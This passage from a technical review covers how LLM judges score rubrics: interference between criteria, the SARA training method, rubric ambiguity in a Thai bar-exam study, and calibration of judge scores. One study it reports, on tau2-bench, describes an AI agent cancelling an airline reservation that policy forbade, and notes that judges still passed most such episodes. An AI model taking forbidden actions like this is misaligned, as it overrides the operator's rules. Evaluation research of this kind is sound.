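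- **Reordering** uses the same criteria in several orders, so any change must come from position.
- **Noise injection** adds criteria from unrelated conversations, which the judge should be able to ignore.

The study used three datasets. HealthBench has medical conversations, each with its own yes/no criteria. ResearchQA has scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, and FLASK has general instructions with three skills scored from 1 to 5.

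When Qwen3-32B moved from separate to joint scoring on HealthBench, it gave the same verdict on 88.7% of individual criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion for only 36% of items. The share of items is lower because each item was scored on up to ten criteria, and one changed verdict stops an item from fully matching. If verdicts changed independently, 88.7% agreement on each of ten criteria would leave 30% of items fully identical.

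The number of criteria mattered more on ResearchQA than on HealthBench. On ResearchQA, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, agreement was 89.5% with two criteria and 88.4% with eight, so scoring just one other criterion at the same time caused nearly all the interference.

Reordering the criteria and adding irrelevant ones also had large effects on scores. Qwen3-14B's scores stayed fully identical on only 26% of items when the ResearchQA criteria were reordered, and Qwen3-32B's did on 20% when unrelated criteria were added.

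The researchers argue that this isn't random variation, because repeated runs with different random seeds agreed on at least 98% of verdicts. But a borderline verdict might change after any edit to the prompt, even a harmless rewording. None of the four tests measures this, so some of the apparent interference may be general sensitivity to the prompt.

### Training a judge to resist interference

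The same researchers propose a training method called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA). It needs no human scores or stronger model. Instead, it uses the judge's behaviour in separate scoring as the target for joint scoring. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge receives an answer and a shuffled list of criteria, sometimes with unrelated ones added. It writes an analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
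2. A program divides this reply into the analysis of each criterion and the remaining text, which includes the verdicts and formatting.
3. A second copy of the judge, called the teacher, processes each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word).
4. Training changes the judge so that its own probabilities, computed with all the criteria in the prompt, move closer to the teacher's.
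5. The teacher's parameters then move very slightly towards the judge's. They keep 99.9% of their old value at each step, so the target stays stable.

The difference to be reduced in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i \sum_{t \in A_i} \mathrm{JSD}\!\left(p_t \,\|\, q_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of tokens in the analysis of criterion $i$, and $A$ is the set of all analysis tokens. The judge's probabilities at token $t$ are $p_t$, and the teacher's are $q_t^{(i)}$. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

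A second term, with a weight of 0.4, compares the judge with the teacher on the verdicts and formatting, this time with all the criteria in both prompts. The verdicts therefore change because the analyses before them change, not because SARA trains them directly to match those from separate calls. Without the second term, the judge stopped producing usable replies within tens of steps.

The table shows the share of items with fully identical verdicts in separate and joint scoring, before and after training.

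| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

SARA didn't help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where agreement on single criteria fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The researchers suggest that this judge was already fairly consistent and that yes/no verdicts provide a weaker training signal than graded scores. The HealthBench test set has only about 50 items, so Qwen3-14B's gain there amounts to about two conversations. The gains on the other datasets are much larger, and some extend to datasets not used in training. After training only on ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B's agreement on single FLASK criteria rose from 72% to 82%.

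The method also worked less well when the judge reasoned at length before answering. For Qwen3-14B, the share of fully identical ResearchQA items then rose only from 22% to 29%, partly because the program did not reliably match each part of the reasoning to its criterion. This limits the method's use with current reasoning models.

Greater consistency didn't always bring better verdicts. With GPT-4.1 as the reference judge on HealthBench, agreement rose after training from 72.6% to 75.5% for Llama-3.1-8B's joint verdicts, but fell from 77.3% to 73.1% for Qwen3-8B's.

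Before training, both of these small judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint than in separate scoring. GPT-4.1 isn't a human reference, but the result is still a reason to doubt that separate verdicts are always the right target. The researchers note that related criteria can provide useful context, and that SARA can't distinguish this from harmful interference.

### Does separate scoring make judges more accurate?

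In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend using a single prompt containing the original rubric by default. They found that "criteria decomposition" consistently did worse. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, the average error against expert scores was 10% to 15% of the scale with the single prompt and 20% to 39% with decomposition.

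However, decomposing a rubric is different from scoring its criteria separately. A language model rewrote the rubric as new subcriteria, and the researchers fitted the subcriteria's weights to 85 synthetic examples. The new wording or the weights could explain the extra errors.

Dev and colleagues' "list-of-items" method is much closer to separate scoring. It makes one call per checklist item, gets a yes/no verdict from each, and adds up the results. The table shows the average error of the total score, as a percentage of the scale. The biology set has 48 answers, and the agent set has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier.

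| Judge | Biology, one call | Biology, call per item | Agent logs, one call | Agent logs, call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |

Separate calls helped the three smaller judges on the biology answers and hurt the two larger ones. On the agent logs, separate calls hurt all five. The 95% intervals overlap in every comparison, so the results are suggestive at best. All five judges are now old, and none is a reasoning model. Dev and colleagues advise considering separate calls for small models and long checklists, as long as evaluators check the results against those from the single prompt.

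The most direct comparison uses newer judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three LLM judges score the same criteria in separate calls and together in one call. They took the material from seven benchmarks with human labels and divided it into nine sets, with 5,003 verdicts per judge. This gave 27 comparisons of accuracy, one for each judge on each set.

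The two modes were equivalent to within five percentage points in 16 of these, and seven were inconclusive. Only four showed a clear difference. Joint scoring raised accuracy on essays by English learners by 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It lowered Luna's accuracy on answers to everyday questions by 5.3 points and Gemini's on chatbot replies by 4.5. Only the two gains remained clear after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Without the learner essays, no judge's overall accuracy differed clearly between the modes.

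Accuracy can fall on one criterion despite a clear improvement overall. Luna's accuracy on the learner essays rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion.

Some verdicts changed between modes even though accuracy differed only slightly. The table shows how many changed, how many changed when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the joint calls for a tenth of the items, and what each mode cost.

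| Judge | Changed between modes | Changed on a rerun | Cost, separate | Cost, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Ordinary variation between runs could therefore account for more than half of the changes. Interference probably caused most of the rest, although the two modes ran eight days apart and the models could have changed in between. Since overall accuracy barely moved, the changes must have corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

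The studies are easier to reconcile because they measured different things. Sunkavalli measured how strongly a judge's scores moved together, and the SARA researchers measured whether its verdicts stayed the same. Dev and colleagues and Rao and Callison-Burch measured how close the scores came to human ones. Scoring each criterion in a separate call can halve the halo effect, and scoring them together can change many verdicts, without either method being clearly more accurate.

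Comparing judges with human labels may also fail to show a benefit of separate scoring. Rao and Callison-Burch report that on HelpSteer2, the set of chatbot replies, the labels for correctness correlate at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness. A judge that scored general helpfulness for both criteria would therefore look accurate on this dataset, even if it hadn't separated the two.

The effect of scoring criteria separately also depends on whether the judge must explain its verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, tested joint and separate scoring with 12 judges. It used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight. Without explanations, separate scoring was only 0.2 points worse than joint scoring. The gap grew to 3.0 points when judges had to explain their verdicts, because explanations helped joint scoring and hurt separate scoring.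 In separate calls, asking for an explanation lowered macro-F1 by 4.6 points on truthfulness but barely changed it on naturalness. Sunkavalli's judges gave no explanations, so the reduction in halo may not carry over to judges that do.

On current evidence, accuracy alone is not a reason to score criteria separately. Separate scoring makes more sense when someone will use the individual scores, for example to find out whether a model is weak on tone or completeness, because the halo effect obscures that difference.

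In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, scoring criteria separately needed 4.9 times as many requests as scoring them together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the money went on the text that the judges generated, and a judge has to reason about and explain every criterion either way. For Luna and DeepSeek, providers also charged less for the instructions repeated at the start of each request. The difference in cost grows with the number of criteria. For Gemini, separate scoring cost 1.3 times as much on HealthBench, which had an average of two criteria per item, and 2.5 times as much on dialogues with ten.

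## Rubric wording that permits more than one reading

Two careful judges can notice the same flaw in an answer and still score the answer differently, because the rubric doesn't specify how much the flaw should lower the score. Correcting for each judge's severity doesn't help much, since the judges may agree on every answer that the rubric does cover.

### One missing citation, two score bands

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three certified examiners and 26 LLM judges scored the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar examination. Every grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

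The regulation ties the score to two things: whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. For a correct conclusion, the bands are:

| Reasoning | Unusable | Some | Acceptable | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 0–1 | 2–5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |

One question concerned a company's liability to outsiders who had dealt with it in good faith. The model answer relies on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, a good-faith exception to the general rule in Section 1023. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without naming Section 1023/1. Their scores were:

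| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three examiners accepted the conclusions as correct. On the first answer, examiner A thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable. B and C thought the reasoning was good because the candidate had applied the exception in substance. The regulation has no rule for this case and permits both readings. The three LLM judges also named the missing section in all nine of their explanations. On the first answer, they chose the "acceptable" band, which none of the examiners had used.

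A was slightly stricter than B and C on the other 12 answers, averaging 5.5 against 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C, but scored the three disputed answers much lower, averaging 1.3 against 6.7 and 7.2. These three answers account for most of the examiners' disagreement, since alpha rose from 0.36 to 0.73 when they were excluded.

Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on the disputed answers, three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.3. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that LLM judges converge on the majority reading and that none reproduces A's. The judges clearly lean towards B and C, but "converge" is a little strong, since only 16 of the 22 averages lie between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's scores. The averages also hide some odd scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the middle group because it gave two answers 3.5 and one 7.5, the only two scores it used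 on any of the 15 answers. Nano gave 1, 0.5 and 5.5, close to A's scores on two of the three answers.

Developers who pick the judge that agrees best with the examiners overall will usually pick one that sides with B and C, who outnumber A. The study can't show how common such splits are, because it includes only three answers. The examiners also didn't discuss the regulation before grading, so nobody knows whether A would have kept the low scores after hearing the other two.

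### Rewriting the clauses that divide judges

Written guidance clearly affects agreement. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed the regulation from the prompt, alpha among the three LLM judges in the table fell from 0.77 to 0.57. An obvious remedy is to find the unclear parts of a rubric and rewrite them. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested this without using any human scores to choose or edit the wording:

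1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each criterion into clauses that a judge can pass or fail separately.
2. Five LLM judges apply every clause to a development set (a fifth of the data) and briefly explain their verdicts.
3. A program calculates how often two judges gave different verdicts on each clause. Five judges form ten pairs, so if three pass an item and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.
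4. The program selects the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five per criterion and never more than half of them.
5. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the items that split the judges and their explanations. If the development set has items that all five judges passed and items that all five failed, up to two of each become examples.
6. The judges score the rest of the data with the new rubric.

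Any rewriting might raise agreement, especially if it adds examples, so as a control the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the program had not selected. Each version of the rubric had 23 rewritten clauses across the datasets SummEval, HealthBench and USR, the last of which contains chat replies.

The table shows the differences, with 95% intervals. Agreement with people is measured by rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and by macro-F1 for HealthBench.

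| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original rubric | Alpha, compared with random rewriting | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

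On SummEval, rewriting the disputed rubric clauses raised agreement among the judges (alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses gave an alpha of 0.572, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed ones. The judges' agreement with the expert scores did not detectably change.

The other two datasets showed no clear effect. Han and Kim had decided in advance to ignore changes in alpha below 0.05, and the gain on USR was smaller. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians fell, but the change was not significant after correction for nine tests. HealthBench was also a weak test of the method, because the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the scored items and no examples were added to those clauses.

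Random rewriting led to slightly better agreement with people than targeted rewriting on all three datasets, by 0.007 to 0.022. The interval for each difference includes zero, so this is only a hint that the targeted edits did harm.

Rewording a clause can make judges agree more with each other but less with experts. Suppose a clause tells judges to penalize unimportant information in a summary. Three judges fail a summary because it includes background, and two pass it, so four of the ten pairs agree. The editor rewrites the clause to rule out background, all five judges now fail the summary, and all ten pairs agree. The number of judges who match the experts rises from three to five if the experts also dislike background, but falls from two to zero if they welcome it. Alpha rises either way, and the editor has no information about which case applies.

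Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human scores or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Their editor was a Claude model, as were three of their five judges, so its edits may have favoured wording that those three read alike.

### Wording that judges misread

Judges sometimes return the wrong verdict even when a criterion's intended meaning is clear. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check with invented conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response asked follow-up questions and should fail, then returned the value for "criterion met". GPT-6 Luna returned the same wrong verdict. The rubric's writers could address this by avoiding criteria in which "met" means that something is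 absent, since there is no difference of opinion to settle.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) tested more directly whether a judge follows the wording. A language model rewrote HealthBench criteria to mean the opposite, while the conversation and the response stayed the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another.

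Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. They take this as a sign that the wording contains cues to the verdict, which the judge may be using as a shortcut. But the classifier could beat chance even if the judge used no shortcut, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. It could learn, for example, that few responses give an exact dose.

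The reversal test is better evidence because it compares two verdicts on the same response. But a small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have gotten some of them wrong, and the only judge was a small model from 2024. Current judges probably fail less often, although the Haiku and Luna errors show that negated criteria can still cause mistakes.

### Adding examples with human scores

Scored examples can show a judge where people set the boundaries between scores. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave two judges three example essays with human scores (one high, one medium and one low) and more context about the task. The judges scored each criterion in a separate call both with and without these additions, so the number of calls can't explain the difference in results.

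GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores rose on all 13 combinations of essay task and criterion, by 0.01 to 0.11. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement clearly rose on two combinations and clearly fell on three. On a second dataset, where judges answered yes/no questions about whether a response had followed its instructions, neither model's agreement clearly changed. The examples in that dataset came from other instructions and had different questions, so they gave the judges little to compare with.

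GPT-4o's scores moved closer to people's scores in Huynh and colleagues' study, but the judges' scores in Han and Kim's study did not. The source of the examples may explain the difference. Huynh and colleagues used examples that people had scored, while Han and Kim used items on which the LLM judges already agreed. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation remains untested.

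Judges who learn from scored examples pick up the views of whoever scored them. The Thai regulation could, for instance, include a scored essay that lacks the decisive citation. A judge would learn to give such essays about 7 if examiner B had scored the example, and about 1 if examiner A had.

### Learning from human preferences

Many developers already have records of which of two responses people preferred. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to select criteria. A judge scores both responses on each criterion, and the criterion stays in the rubric only if the preferred response gets the higher score often enough. Responses often differ in length, for example, but length is a poor criterion if people prefer the longer response only about half the time.

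With this selection, the judge picked the response people preferred in 68.6% of pairs, up from 65.0%. The gain is modest, and the method can't settle what a single criterion means, because people chose between whole responses. They may prefer a friendly answer that lacks a safety warning, but that doesn't make the criterion about warnings wrong.

Roy and colleagues' second repair closes loopholes in the criteria. One model writes a response designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, a judge scores it, and another model checks whether it does defeat that purpose. An editor model then proposes restrictions, such as a cap on the score or a list of things not to reward. The share of these attempts that fooled the judge fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement among the judges, measured by alpha, changed little, from 0.531 to 0.519, so it did not reflect the improvement.

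### Dropping disputed criteria

A developer can also remove a disputed criterion instead of rewriting it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently judges can apply criterion $j$ with

$$\hat{q}_j = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of items judged on the criterion, and $n_{\text{agree}}$ is the number on which all the judges agreed. If they were unanimous on 8 of 10 items, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, and a cut-off of 0.80 removes the criterion.

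This is less strict than an earlier method that kept a criterion only if the judges all agreed on every item. Suppose three judges each make independent errors on 5% of verdicts. They give the same verdict on one item with probability $0.95^3 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.86$, and on all of 15 items with probability about 0.10. The earlier method would therefore discard about nine in ten clear criteria.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human verdicts, removing disputed criteria raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human one from 0.604 to 0.743. The second figure is higher because it leaves out the harder criteria, not because the judges got better at applying any of them. On one type of task in a finance benchmark, the same cut-off kept only 286 of 624 criteria, and those removed may have covered qualities that matter to users.

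Agreement among LLM judges is also a poor guide to which criteria people dispute. On JudgmentBench, the correlation between the estimate $\hat{q}_j$ and agreement with the human verdicts was only 0.127. In the Thai study, alpha on the good-faith question was −0.34 among the examiners and 0.68 among the three LLM judges. A filter based on disagreement between LLM judges might well have missed the gap in the regulation.

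### Replacing a judgment with a rule

A program can check some criteria without a judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared LLM judges with a very simple rule on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode.

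The rule fails an episode if the task called for a change to the database and the agent didn't make one, or if the agent made one that the task didn't call for. Im and a colleague also labelled 120 episodes by hand. The table shows how the rule and three judges did on the 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change and on the 55 that the annotators considered entirely correct.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
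|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy text | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy text | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy text | 0 | 40 |
| Rule | 0 | 2 |

Adding the policy text did not fix the judges' failures. It made almost no difference to the two weaker models, and it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that the model marked most of the correct episodes as failures.

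The rule's perfect score on forbidden changes was guaranteed, because Im counted an episode as a forbidden change only if the agent had changed the database when the task didn't call for it, which is exactly what the rule checks. Its low number of false alarms is more informative. The rule also had an advantage over the judges, because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether each task required a change. A company would have to supply this information for every type of request.

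The rule also covers much less than a judge does. The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy text caught 34. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the agent was right to make a change but got the content or the timing wrong.

Rules are harder to use for open-ended text. Han and Kim planned to move suitable clauses to four automatic checks, for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and word overlap with the source. Their editor model matched none of the 75 clauses to a check. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, uses an LLM judge for 90 of its 100 tasks because text-matching rules grade notes, replies and edited files poorly.

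*ShellBench* instead limits the room for interpretation by making each criterion one short true/false statement. Its judge agreed with the annotators' consensus on 89.9% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.75. Safety criteria remained difficult, with the annotators upholding 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. The benchmark doesn't compare short criteria with longer ones, so it doesn't show how much the short wording helped.

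### When more than one score is acceptable

Before revising a criterion, it helps to know whether graders would accept a single meaning if someone pointed it out. They probably would for the HealthBench criterion about follow-up questions. In the Thai case, the Bar Council could add a rule for missing citations, which examiners could follow whatever they had thought before. The council could also replace the judgment about reasoning with two narrower questions, whether the candidate applies the good-faith exception and whether the candidate cites Section 1023/1. Examiners would probably agree on at least the second, and could then argue openly about how many points a citation is worth.

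A clearer definition can also change what a criterion measures. Im and the second annotator at first agreed on 65% of episodes when judging whether the agent had complied with the company's policy. They met and decided to consider only the final result, ignoring any mistakes the agent had corrected along the way. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was only 0.31, because both now answered "compliant" more often and so matched more often by chance. A company that cares about corrected mistakes would need a separate criterion for them.

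For some criteria, no definition will satisfy everyone. People disagree about whether a harsh joke is toxic because their values and circumstances differ. A rewritten rubric can make all the judges apply one side's definition, but it won't resolve the disagreement.

One person may also find more than one rating reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that most rating tasks hide this by demanding a single choice. They propose asking for a *response set*, which contains every rating that the person considers reasonable. For a yes/no question, and leaving out careless errors, their model gives the share of people who choose "yes" as

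$$P(\text{yes}) = \theta_{\text{yes}} + f\,\theta_{\text{both}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{yes}}$ is the share who find only "yes" reasonable, $\theta_{\text{both}}$ is the share who find both answers reasonable, and $f$ is how often people in the second group pick "yes" when they have to choose.

Suppose 20% of people consider only "toxic" a reasonable label for a comment, 30% consider only "not toxic" reasonable, and 50% accept both. If those who accept both pick "toxic" 80% of the time, "toxic" gets 60% of the votes. If they pick it 20% of the time, it gets only 30%. The majority verdict changes even though nobody's view of the comment has. In the first case, a judge that answers "not toxic" counts as wrong, although 80% of people consider its answer reasonable.

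Rubric wording that permits more than one reading can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge they selected with the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several acceptable ratings. For yes/no criteria, a simple fix is to add a "maybe" option and instruct judges to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

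Response sets would not have resolved the Thai case if each examiner considered only one band reasonable. Keeping the examiners' scores separate is useful there. The three examiners gave the first disputed answer 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. The LLM judges that gave it 5.5 look almost perfect against that average, even though none of the examiners placed the answer in that band.

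## Mapping judge scores onto the human scale

*Calibration* corrects differences in severity and use of the scale by fitting a map from the judge's raw scores to the human scale. It doesn't change the judge or its prompt, so it is easy to redo, but it needs some items that humans have scored.

Those items form the *anchor set*. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. Draw items at random from the material that the judge will score. Hand-picked items may give a map that doesn't suit the rest.
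2. Have people score them with the final rubric, without seeing the judge's scores. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendation systems, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which tends to pull people's labels towards it.
3. Run the judge on the same items with the prompt, scale and model version that it will use later.
4. Fit the map on some of the anchors and measure its error on the others. A map usually looks too good on the scores used to fit it.
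5. Check that the map beats both the raw scores and a trivial alternative, which is to give every item the average human score.

### Four maps

In the formulas below, $j$ is a raw judge score. Over the anchor set, the judge's scores have mean $\bar{j}$ and standard deviation $s_J$, and the human scores have mean $\bar{h}$ and standard deviation $s_H$.

A *mean offset* adds the same number to every score:

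$$g(j) = j + (\bar{h} - \bar{j})$$

*Linear matching* gives the judge's scores the human mean and the human spread:

$$g(j) = \bar{h} + \frac{s_H}{s_J}\,(j - \bar{j})$$

Suppose the judge's scores have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while human scores have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Adding the 0.6 offset turns a raw 3.5 into 4.1. Linear matching turns it into 4.6, because a score one standard deviation above the judge's mean is mapped to one standard deviation above the human mean. An offset is enough for a judge that is always one point too high, but a judge that also uses too little of the scale needs linear matching. Some linearly matched scores will fall outside the scale and need capping, such as a raw 4.5, which would become 6.6.

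*Equipercentile matching*, also called quantile matching, replaces a score with the human score that has the same rank in its distribution:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

Here $F_J(j)$ is the share of anchors that the judge scores $j$ or lower, and $F_H^{-1}$ of that share is the matching human score. This can correct a judge that is accurate on weak answers and too strict on strong ones, which a straight line can't. Suppose a judge gives 10% of the anchors a 3, 30% a 4 and 60% a 5, while people give 10% a 2, 30% a 3, 30% a 4 and 30% a 5. The map turns the judge's 3 into a 2 and the judge's 4 into a 3. The judge's 5 stays a 5, because the map can't separate the answers people would have given a 4 from the rest.

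*Isotonic regression* looks for the map that comes closest to the individual human scores $h_i$ without ever decreasing:

$$g = \arg\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_i \big(h_i - g(j_i)\big)^2$$

To find the mapping, a program averages the human scores at each judge score, then merges neighbouring judge scores whose averages are in the wrong order. For example, if equal numbers of answers get a 2, 3 and 4 from the judge, and their human averages are 2.5, 2.1 and 4.0, the 2s and 3s both become 2.3. This method also handles uneven use of the scale, but it creates new ties.

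None of the four can correct a different ranking or remove random variation between runs.

### Human-looking scores or accurate scores

Linear matching makes the judge's scores look like human scores as a group, but it doesn't bring each one as close as possible to its human score. Ordinary linear regression does that, among straight lines. It multiplies the slope by $r$, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones:

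$$g(j) = \bar{h} + r\,\frac{s_H}{s_J}\,(j - \bar{j})$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the raw 3.5 in the example becomes 4.2 instead of 4.6. Regression pulls scores towards the average because a high score from an imperfect judge is partly luck. The root mean squared errors of the two maps, ignoring errors in fitting them, are

$$\text{matching: } s_H\sqrt{2(1-r)} \qquad\qquad \text{regression: } s_H\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

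In the example, these errors are 0.89 and 0.80. Giving every answer the average human score has an error of $s_H$, or 1.0. When the correlation is below 0.5, linear matching does worse than this, so its scores look realistic but are misleading for individual items. Regression has a smaller error, but its scores have a spread of only 0.6 here, so it would greatly underestimate how many answers deserve a 5.

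### Calibration in the essay audit

Sunkavalli tested three maps on the Portuguese essays, which have totals from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli drew 100 anchors at random, measured the error on 400 other essays, and repeated this 200 times. This test was not part of the pre-registered plan. The table gives the average error for the 12 judges and the verdicts of one severe judge, Nova Lite, at a pass mark of 600.

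| Map | Typical error | Wrongly failed (Nova Lite) | Wrongly passed (Nova Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The difference between the offset (95% interval 148 to 173) and the linear map (142 to 167) is too small to be sure of. Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to the map overfitting quirks of the 100 anchors.

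The two error formulas suggest another explanation. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them average 0.515. With these values, a map that reproduces the human spread should have an error of about 177 points, however many anchors there are, and a regression should have an error of about 154. The equipercentile and linear results, respectively, match these predictions almost exactly. The "linear equating" in the audit therefore probably worked like regression, and most of the extra error in equipercentile matching probably came from matching the human spread, so more anchors would not have reduced it much.

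The uncalibrated judges, with an error of 191 points, were less accurate than giving every essay the average human score. That would have an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores.

Applying an offset to Nova Lite's scores cut its wrong verdicts from 57% of all essays to 26%, which is still too many for a judge that decides alone who passes. Nova Lite had the lowest correlation of the 12 judges, so others may do better, and some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the practice websites' scores. But the calibration could only move the pass mark, not improve how Nova Lite ranked the essays near it.

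### Checking for version changes

A map fitted to one version of a judge can be wrong for the next. Sunkavalli simulated a simple monitor that scores a fixed set of essays with both versions and runs a paired t-test on the differences. It needs no human scores. With 20 essays, the monitor had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger version changes in the audit, which ranged from 45 to 133 points. It raised a false alarm in 4% to 6% of checks.

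Detecting the 19-point change between two Claude Opus versions took about 100 essays. The difference between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. Even at 47 points, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is easy to miss. The number of essays needed for monitoring therefore depends on the smallest shift that would matter.

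Tracking weighted kappa instead requires human scores and works less well. With 20 essays, it had only a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point change between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and it doesn't show whether scores went up or down.

After detecting a shift, a developer can fit a new map. Calibrating each Sonnet version on 100 anchors removed the false 133-point drop, and the comparison then had a typical error of 6.6 points. Developers should save the old version's scores on the monitoring set, because the provider can withdraw that version at any time.

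### Calibrating judges of conversations

A small anchor set can put different judges on a common scale without making any of them a good judge. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had models rate 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers on a scale from 0 to 10. The human scores came from the speakers' survey answers about how well the conversation had gone.

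They measured success by the Wasserstein distance between the judge's scores and the human ones. For two lists of equal length, this is the average gap between scores in the same position after both lists are sorted. The distance doesn't depend on which conversation got which score, so a judge could have a distance of zero and still rank the conversations at random.

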